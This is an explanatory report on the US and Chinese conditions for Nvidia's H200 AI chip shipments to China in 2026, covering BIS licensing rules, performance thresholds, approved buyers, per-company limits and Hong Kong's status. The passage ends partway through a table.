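# The conditions on Nvidia's AI chip shipments to China in September 2026

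## What was shipped, and who had to approve it

*Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, published by the technology site BGR on 7 September 2026, reported that Nvidia had made a first shipment of its H200 chips to China. It described two deliveries in August of about 10,000 chips each, one to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and one to the internet company Tencent. The Financial Times had published the same figures on 18 August and placed the deliveries "in recent weeks", according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), so most of what became news in September had happened in July and August. BGR reported that the chips could go no further than Hong Kong and that the buyers could use them only there. But the Financial Times reported that both batches had entered mainland China, and that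 Beijing wanted to keep the rest of each company's allowance outside the mainland.

These were the first H200 sales to China in meaningful numbers. The US government had barred the chip from China until December 2025, and after that both the US and Chinese governments had to approve sales. Washington wanted American companies to profit from an older chip without giving up the country's lead in computing power. Beijing wanted its leading AI companies to have some of the chips, but not so many that Chinese chipmakers would lose their customers.

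### The H200

AI chips perform very many calculations at once, which AI models require and ordinary processors do poorly, as ABC News explains in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Companies fill data centres with servers that often hold eight of these chips each. The chips are used for training and inference. To train a model, they process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it.

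An H200 can be used for both training and inference. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in The Information that Reuters cites in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The newer and stronger Blackwell generation remained off limits to Chinese buyers. Reuters describes the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match, particularly when customers combine it with Nvidia's software. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price of a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, one person told Reuters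 in a report carried by AsiaOne. These prices are only a rough guide to how the chips rank, because they also reflect short supply.

Nvidia designs the H200, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes. This helps explain two of the US conditions. Only a few companies can produce such chips, and their factories have struggled to keep up with demand, so each H200 made for a Chinese customer could in principle take the place of a chip for an American one. The US government therefore asked for evidence about supply. It also offered its more favourable treatment only to chips shipped from the United States, although the finished chips start out abroad.

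### The two permissions

A chip bound for a data centre in mainland China needed an export licence from the US government and an import approval from the Chinese government. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so chips could be shipped and stored there without the import approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, grants the licences. An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. To apply, the exporter describes the goods, identifies the company that will finally receive them (the "ultimate consignee") and supplies any required certifications. BIS and other government agencies then decide. For the H200 and similar chips, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule, set out what an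 application had to contain. It took effect on 15 January.

The conditions applied at different stages. When applying, the exporter had to show, among other things, that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers. Before each shipment left the country, an independent laboratory had to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the application had described. Other conditions bound the buyer after delivery. For example, a Chinese company that rented out computing time on its H200s had to screen its customers so that military users could not reach the chips over a network. BIS committed to routinely confirming the exporter's certifications by any method it thought appropriate.

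Chips as powerful as the H200 already needed a licence before 2026. The January 2026 rule changed the standard for judging applications. Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The rule moved the H200 to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its facts and approval is not guaranteed.

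The difference affects whether companies apply at all, because an exporter that expects a refusal has little reason to do so. BIS gave this as the reason for its estimate that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year.

Case-by-case review also applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, and only for chips below certain performance limits. The presumption of denial remained unless the exporter supplied the certifications or committed to supplying them before export. It also still covered re-exports (shipments of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another) and exports from abroad, as the law firm Covington stressed in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Nvidia therefore could not get case-by-case review for an H200 sent straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen.

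Little is publicly known about how BIS used its discretion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the department had given lawmakers a list of the H200 applications and their status, but the list is confidential, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The names of approved buyers are therefore known mostly from Reuters' unnamed sources, and the number of applications BIS refused is not public.

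Even less information is available on the Chinese side. A company that wanted H200s had to apply for approval and state how many chips it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). According to press reports, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, approves each purchase. Neither the NDRC nor the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology answered when Reuters asked about the imports in November. The deliveries that reached the mainland came under case-by-case import licences, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Both governments therefore decided purchase by purchase. The American criteria are published in the Federal Register, while accounts of the Chinese criteria come from people close to the companies, who told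 reporters what officials had told the companies.

Each delivery needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any. ByteDance and Tencent later had US permission for up to 100,000 chips each and received about a tenth of that. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's approval. For most of 2026, then, the lack of Chinese rather than US approval kept deliveries low. Nvidia could also stop shipments, and did so in November despite having US approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

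### From announcement to halt

US policy changed after President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. After deliberating with advisers for several weeks, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, and said that Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The announcement did not itself license any sales, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned it into policy five weeks later with its January 2026 rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau presented the rule as following from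 Trump's announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers (Bloomberg). |
| 15 January 2026 | The January 2026 rule took effect, two days after BIS issued it. |
| By May 2026 | The Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies; Nvidia had delivered nothing (AsiaOne). |
| Early July 2026 | News reports appeared that Chinese officials would let leading AI companies buy limited numbers (The Straits Times). |
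| 14 July 2026 | Kessler told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne). |
| 18 August 2026 | The Financial Times reported deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent (Deccan Chronicle). |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China (AsiaOne). |

The first official word of a shipment came seven months after Trump's announcement. BIS took a little over a month to write its rule and had approved buyers by May. The remaining delay is consistent with reports of Chinese reluctance, since the first shipments came to light within days of the news that Beijing would permit some purchases. Even then, the quantities were small. Kessler's "very few" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

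In late August, after delivering the first chips, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). But it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Three weeks later, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced a halt to the shipments on an earnings call. Kress did not say whether the halt was permanent. She also gave no reason for it, so the cause could have been Beijing's restrictions, a decision within Nvidia or something else.

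No report of resumed shipments had appeared by 5 December 2026. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before the earnings call and returned later in November, was still arguing for chip sales to China at the start of December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). On 3 December he testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, where senators from both parties asked about the smuggling of advanced chips into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Smugglers have no licence and so are not bound by licence conditions, but smuggling is easy to confuse with the licensed trade because some H200s reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries and indirect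 routes in the same months that licensed chips were arriving.

### Four questions for any condition

The US set performance limits that determined which chips could qualify for case-by-case review. BIS approved particular buyers, reportedly for up to 100,000 chips each. The main checks were laboratory tests and the screening of remote users. The US government also took a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Unlike the other terms, this charge came from Trump's December 2025 announcement, and the January 2026 rule doesn't include it.

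Beijing reportedly set fewer terms than Washington, and they concerned mainly the buyer. They covered which companies could import H200s, how many, for what work, and whether the chips could enter the mainland at all. Some conflicted with the American terms. BIS was prepared to license chips for delivery to the mainland, where Beijing often did not want them. A Chinese company could hold American approval for 100,000 chips while its own government let in a small fraction.

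## Which chips were allowed

The January 2026 rule defined eligible chips by performance instead of listing them by name. A chip qualified for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, was below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, was below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to the rule's summary, the chip also had to be commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

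Both limits apply to each chip, not to a whole server or data centre. A licensed buyer could therefore connect thousands of H200s into a system far more powerful than any single chip that exceeds the limits.

### Computing power

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. On most AI chips, halving the length doubles the speed, so the result is about the same whichever length the manufacturer quotes. If the results differ, the highest is the chip's TPP.

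Manufacturers' headline speeds need care. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The export rules use the speed without sparsity, which is half as high:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

989.5 × 16 bits = a TPP of 15,832

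With 8-bit numbers, the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. The formula in the regulations instead takes the number of combined multiply-and-add steps and doubles it, because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet figures already include that doubling, so they can be used directly in the calculation above.

AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,918, less than half a percent below the limit of 21,000. BIS did not explain how it chose that limit, but one meant only for the H200 could have been much lower, so BIS probably had AMD's chip in mind.

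The table includes two chips for comparison. The B200 is a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China under earlier restrictions. The H20 figures are those widely reported in the press, and all others are the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions, without sparsity) | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Under both limits? |
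|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 6,000 | 256 | Yes, narrowly on TPP |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 180 | No, over both |

The H20 has 15% of the H200's computing power but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Chinese companies still bought it in large numbers, mainly for inference, where bandwidth often matters more than computing power.

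### Memory bandwidth

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, occupies 70 GB. An H200 reads memory at 4,800 GB per second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds to read the whole model once and can generate at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user.

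The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total, which an H200 can do in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The processor spends the rest of the time waiting for data. This is why the H20 does well at this task despite its much lower TPP, and could write about 57 tokens per second.

Companies reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, since the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading with around 200 simultaneous users on an H200, but with fewer than 40 on an H20. Training also reuses the weights across many examples, so it depends more on computing power. The bandwidth limit therefore mostly affects inference, and the TPP limit mostly affects training. This division is rough. For example, a chip also has to read stored data about each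 user's conversation, so bandwidth matters more when conversations are long.

DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. The rule's definition of total DRAM bandwidth covers both the stacks of fast memory beside the processor in an H200 and the separate memory chips on a graphics card's circuit board, so a manufacturer could not get under the limit by moving memory from one place to the other. Memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices can count towards "interconnect bandwidth" instead, but the notes to the rule require every connection to DRAM to appear in one figure or the other. Applicants had to report interconnect bandwidth, which affects how well chips work together on a large training run, but the rule sets no limit on it.

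The definition also doesn't cover SRAM, a faster and bulkier kind of memory built into the processor. The first inference chip from the American company Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM, with a bandwidth of about 80,000 GB/s. It has no DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth would be zero, and its TPP is only about 6,000. But each chip holds just 230 megabytes, so the 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them.

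### Already on sale in the United States

Without the commercial availability requirement, Nvidia or AMD could have designed a new chip for China that fell just under the two limits, as Nvidia had done under earlier restrictions. The requirement also prevented Chinese buyers from getting a chip before American buyers did.

However, the requirement appears only in the rule's summary, not in the amendments to the regulations, which are the part with legal force. The amendments instead require the applicant to report how many units it had shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. They also limit the total computing power of a chip's exports to China and Macau to half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers in the same product. That limit is zero for a chip that no American customer had bought, so the result is the same.

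A chip that went on sale in the United States after 15 January 2026 was ineligible according to the summary, but under the amendments it could qualify once Americans had bought enough of it. An applicant could base its argument on the text of the regulations, but BIS still had discretion to refuse the licence.

### Borderline chips

Trump had excluded Blackwell chips from the H200 deal, but the rule does not mention Blackwell or any other generation, so a weakened Blackwell chip would have been judged on its specifications and sales. In 2025 Nvidia planned such a chip for China, the B30A. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes* cites Reuters reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to pay as much as $24,000 for it. Reuters said it had about half the computing power of the B300, a stronger chip in the same family as the B200.

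The B30A, which is half a B300, would have exceeded the TPP limit. Its TPP would have been about 18,000 with 8-bit numbers, which is under the limit, but at least 27,000 with 4-bit numbers, because Nvidia gave the B300 extra speed with those. The limit applies to a chip's highest TPP across all number lengths.

Half a B200 would be harder to exclude, because its TPP of 18,000 and bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s would both be lower than the MI325X's. If Nvidia had made it only for China, the main obstacle to case-by-case review would have been the requirement that the chip also be sold in the United States.

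A chip can also meet the limit on computing power but exceed the one on bandwidth. If Nvidia joined the H200's processor to the B200's memory, the TPP would still be 15,832, but the bandwidth would rise to 8,000 GB/s. In the example of the 70 GB model, the new chip could answer a single user about two-thirds faster than an H200. Applications to sell it to China would again face a presumption of denial.

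Manufacturers can change a chip's specifications after launch. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that running its processor half a percent faster would put it over. A manufacturer hoping to sell in China would more likely slow down a stronger chip to get it under the limit. The rule does not forbid this, but the applicant must explain any change in specifications since the chip's launch or since earlier shipments, and an independent laboratory must test the chips being exported.

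A slowed B200 would probably still not have qualified. To compare exports with American sales, the rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. On a plain reading, a B200 with different figures is a different product, so its exporter would have had no American sales to compare with the Chinese ones.

### Cards below the licence threshold

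These conditions applied only to chips powerful enough to need a licence. Under thresholds dating from 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres generally needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more. Data-centre chips could need one at lower scores if they packed a lot of computing power into a small area. Exporters of weaker chips generally did not have to apply, so they avoided the laboratory test, the screening of remote users and the limit based on American sales. They were still barred from selling to military users or to companies on the US government's blacklists.

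The H20's TPP of 2,368 was below the general thresholds, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence anyway.

Nvidia's main product for Chinese buyers below the threshold in late 2026 was the RTX PRO 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations. Nvidia introduced it in September without a press release (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). The card is a Blackwell product, so the US ban on Blackwell sales to China covered data-centre chips such as the B200 and B300 but not the whole generation. It has the same processor configuration as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, with 21,760 cores, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. It has more memory than the RTX 5090 (84 GB, up from 32 GB) but 22% less memory bandwidth (1,398 GB/s, down from 1,792 GB/s). It is rated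 at 600 watts.

Nvidia probably chose the bandwidth deliberately. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier card that Nvidia made only for China, also had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s threshold in the restrictions that had stopped sales of the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* notes that the earlier card also had 84 GB of memory.

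The TPP of the new card, the RTX PRO 5500, is harder to establish. At the full speed of an RTX 5090, it would be about 6,700, well above 4,800. But Nvidia may have restricted the card's speed on AI calculations, as it did with the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China. The 5090 D has as many cores as the ordinary 5090, but the restriction gives it a TPP of 4,750. Nvidia could also be relying on an exception that lets exporters ship some chips not meant for data centres after notifying BIS. Reuters describes the card only as "export-compliant" in its reports, including the one AsiaOne carried in November.

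The card is still useful for inference. It could hold the 70 GB model from the earlier example and write up to 20 tokens per second for one user, a little under a third of the H200's rate. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The cards are priced at about $11,400 each, and the companies plan to use them mainly for inference, according to Stan (2026), *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. An American reseller listed the same card at $17,999, according to TechRadar.

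This demand was new. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million of the earlier China-only card in the second half of 2025, but large Chinese companies showed little interest, according to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025). Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that China's internet regulator then told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Two people told Reuters that Chinese companies had been waiting for a more powerful chip. By October 2026 they had largely given up hope of getting one, and they were still short of computing capacity.

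Most of the new orders will go unfilled for some time. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, Stan reported. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, while two sources said Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million.

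In early November Bloomberg gave a similar total of $70 billion, at about $11,000 per card. It reported that roughly 1% of the cards, some tens of thousands, would arrive over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. The two delivery estimates may cover different periods, so they do not necessarily conflict.

If Nvidia filled 5% to 10% of an order for 3 million cards, the buyers would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, their combined computing power would equal that of about 45,000 to 90,000 H200s. That is several times what ByteDance and Tencent together received in August, and Nvidia would not have needed a licence for any of the cards.

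A later US rule could complicate these sales. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued interim regulations meant to keep "foreign actors" from using advanced computing based on American technology, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Nvidia warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. It is unclear whether the rule affects direct sales of the RTX PRO 5500.

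## Which companies could buy, how many chips, and where they could be used

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China. In practice, an approved customer was a company that BIS had named in an export licence. The January 2026 rule contains no list of such customers, and meeting published criteria was not enough to become one. Nvidia had to apply for licences for particular buyers and quantities, and a licence to supply Tencent did not allow it to supply anyone else. For some other goods, BIS publishes the names of trusted foreign buyers, whom exporters can then supply without a licence for each sale, but it had no similar arrangement for the H200.

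### The approved buyers

Reuters reported the first names on 14 May 2026, citing three people briefed on the licences. They said the Commerce Department had cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, along with a few distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Distributors typically resell the chips inside servers, so a licence could name sellers as well as the companies that would use the chips. Lenovo confirmed that it was "one of several companies approved to sell H200 in China" under Nvidia's licence, Quartz (2026) reported.

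On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export licensing records for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. These records are normally confidential, but Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to release them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The exact number was 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

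The US approved the sales from December 2025 through May 2026, and the chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The committee highlighted four buyers that were on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
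| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD (cars and batteries) | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). This fits Reuters' finding in May that Nvidia had delivered nothing.

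Reuters' count of about ten companies is hard to compare with the committee's total because Reuters counted companies cleared to buy the H200, while the committee counted chips, including AMD's. Reuters also reported a limit of 75,000 chips per company. If that limit applied to everyone outside the four named buyers, BIS must have approved at least nine others, or 13 companies in all, to reach 879,868 chips. Some of these companies may have been AMD customers or unknown to Reuters' sources.

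The limit may also have had exceptions. Tencent's 150,000 chips are exactly twice 75,000, so BIS may have applied the limit to each Tencent subsidiary that it licensed instead of to the whole group. Or the total may count some chips twice, for example if Nvidia applied to supply the same customer through two distributors.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, because some applications may still have been pending, and BIS can return an application without deciding on it. Many requests probably failed because of where buyers wanted to use the chips. Hawkins and King report in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that most H200 requests were for use outside China, which Washington had ruled out. Their article appeared in early March, when the US government had authorised only a small number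 of H200 exports, so most approvals probably came between March and May.

The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese companies. In its announcement, the committee did not name these possible fronts or say whether BIS approved the requests.

### Excluded buyers

An applicant had to confirm that the H200s were not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for military use by anyone else, including commercial companies. It also had to confirm that the chips would not be used for work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

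No party to the sale could be on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. BIS added the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. The exclusion applied to distributors and other intermediaries as well as the final user. Listed organisations could not use the chips remotely either.

Throughout 2026, the Entity List did not automatically exclude unlisted subsidiaries of companies on the list, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still refuse to license sales to them. In September 2025 BIS had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November. The suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

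The Pentagon's list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own purchasing, and the January 2026 rule does not exclude the companies on it. Tencent or Alibaba could therefore buy H200s unless BIS judged the company to be a military end user.

Critics thought this too lenient. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon list. But the four companies' combined 272,000 chips are 31% of the chips BIS approved, not of those Nvidia and AMD sent.

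The Pentagon added some buyers to its list of Chinese military companies only after BIS had cleared their licences, Inquisitr noted, citing Bloomberg Law. BIS probably knew the additions were coming. By early March, Washington had designated or planned to designate three of China's four biggest technology companies, according to Hawkins and King. The companies deny being military companies.

### Reported pressure on BIS staff

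Three people told The Information for its November article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

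The Defense, State and Energy departments can review licence applications alongside the Commerce Department. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department considers the case, and a department that objects to the outcome can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. An objection therefore doesn't by itself make an approval improper. What the objections were and whether the departments had a fair chance to appeal matter more.

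Stanciuc includes no response from Kessler or BIS. The Commerce Department defended its H200 licensing the same week, after the House committee published its records. The department told Reuters that the January 2026 rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The statement Reuters quoted does not mention pressure on staff.

It is also unclear which licences the report concerns. The committee's records stop in May, so if Kessler applied the pressure in the summer and autumn, it affected decisions made after the records end. BIS may by then have approved more than 879,868 chips.

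### The limit per company

The January 2026 rule does not limit how many chips one company can buy, but press reports give two different figures for such a limit. In March, officials were discussing 75,000 H200s per company, with AMD's equivalent chips counting towards the same limit. In May, Reuters reported that the licences included the 75,000 limit. In August, the Financial Times reported that the United States had approved purchases of up to 100,000 H200s per company, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. James gave the same figure.

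The committee's records fit the lower figure better, since BIS approved exactly 75,000 chips for Alibaba and twice that for Tencent. BIS may have raised the limit after May, or the Financial Times' sources may have been imprecise.

Officials wanted a limit for each company because they worried about how many chips one buyer could connect. They had already set an upper bound of one million H200s for China as a whole, Hawkins and King reported, but a cluster of that size would be one of the world's largest supercomputers. A company with 75,000 chips could fill a mid-sized data centre drawing about 100 megawatts. OpenAI plans several sites that would each draw at least ten times as much. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia that they wanted more than twice the proposed limit.

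The one-million limit is not in the rule either. If it was still in force in May, the approvals had used 88% of it.

### The 50% limit

The rule itself limits each product's total exports to China and Macau to half of its American sales. The rule's introduction describes this limit as a share of shipments, while the binding text sets it in terms of TPP. Both measures give the same limit for a single product such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP.

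If all 879,868 approved chips had been H200s, exporting them would have required American sales of at least:

879,868 ÷ 0.5 = 1,759,736 H200s

In computing power, the exports would have had a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion, and the American sales about 27.9 billion.

In reality, some of the chips were AMD's, and the limit applies to each product separately. If 100,000 were MI325Xs and the other 779,868 were H200s, AMD would have needed to sell at least 200,000 MI325Xs to American customers, and Nvidia about 1.56 million H200s. Nvidia's sales and sales of AMD's newer chips would not have counted toward AMD's requirement.

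American sales count from the product's launch until the date of the licence application. This favours older chips, because their exporters can count all the sales from before the rule existed. But American customers have been moving to Blackwell chips, so Nvidia's limit for the H200 will probably grow slowly. The rule includes only chips for use in the United States, so those that an American company bought for a data centre in Europe do not count.

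For shipments to China, the rule refers to chips "exported", not chips licensed, so on that wording an unused licence takes up none of the limit. The roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in August required only about 40,000 American sales. The roughly 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong in early November would have required about 1.2 million if Nvidia had exported them all under licence.

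BIS can check how close Nvidia and AMD came to their limits by using the sales figures in their applications, but outsiders cannot, because neither company publishes how many of these chips it sells in the United States.

### Chinese companies' data centres abroad

Case-by-case review covered users in China or Macau whatever their nationality, so a German carmaker's data centre in Shanghai could qualify. It did not cover Chinese companies' data centres in third countries.

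BIS has controlled sales to Chinese companies abroad since October 2023. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. China is under such an embargo. The January 2026 rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies abroad.

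If Nvidia applied to send H200s from the United States to a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia, BIS would apply the presumption of denial because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. It would do so even if it had already licensed the same chips for ByteDance in China. The presumption would also apply if ByteDance bought the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, because the rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

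Alibaba had applied to use H200s in Malaysian data centres, according to Hawkins and King. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told lawmakers in January that the rules do not let Chinese companies build data centres abroad "to compete with American hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies. The restriction therefore had a commercial purpose as well as a security one. It also meant Nvidia could more easily get permission to send an H200 to Beijing than to a Chinese company in Malaysia.

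For most of 2026, ByteDance could also rent Nvidia chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance without a US licence.

BIS restricted this in November, in the interim rule that Nvidia warned its customers about. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which about 758 H200s would reach:

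12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The new requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips abroad to select videos for TikTok, but its supplier would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a large language model above the threshold. Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

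BIS reviews applications under the new rental restriction case by case. A Chinese company that wanted to use H200s in Malaysia therefore had a better chance of permission if it rented them than if it bought them.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has its own customs territory, but US export rules treat it as part of China. BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Legal summaries of the chip restrictions therefore define China as "including Hong Kong", as in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Macau is still a separate destination under the US rules, which is why the January 2026 rule mentions Macau but not Hong Kong.

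An H200 going from the United States to a data centre in Hong Kong therefore needed a licence, could get case-by-case review, and counted towards the 50% limit, just like one going to Beijing.

Moving the chip on from Hong Kong to the mainland is not a re-export under US rules, because it does not cross a border that those rules recognise. It could still be an "in-country transfer", which means a change in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within the same foreign country. Different moves therefore have different consequences:

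| Move from Hong Kong | Status under US rules | Further US permission |
|---|---|---|
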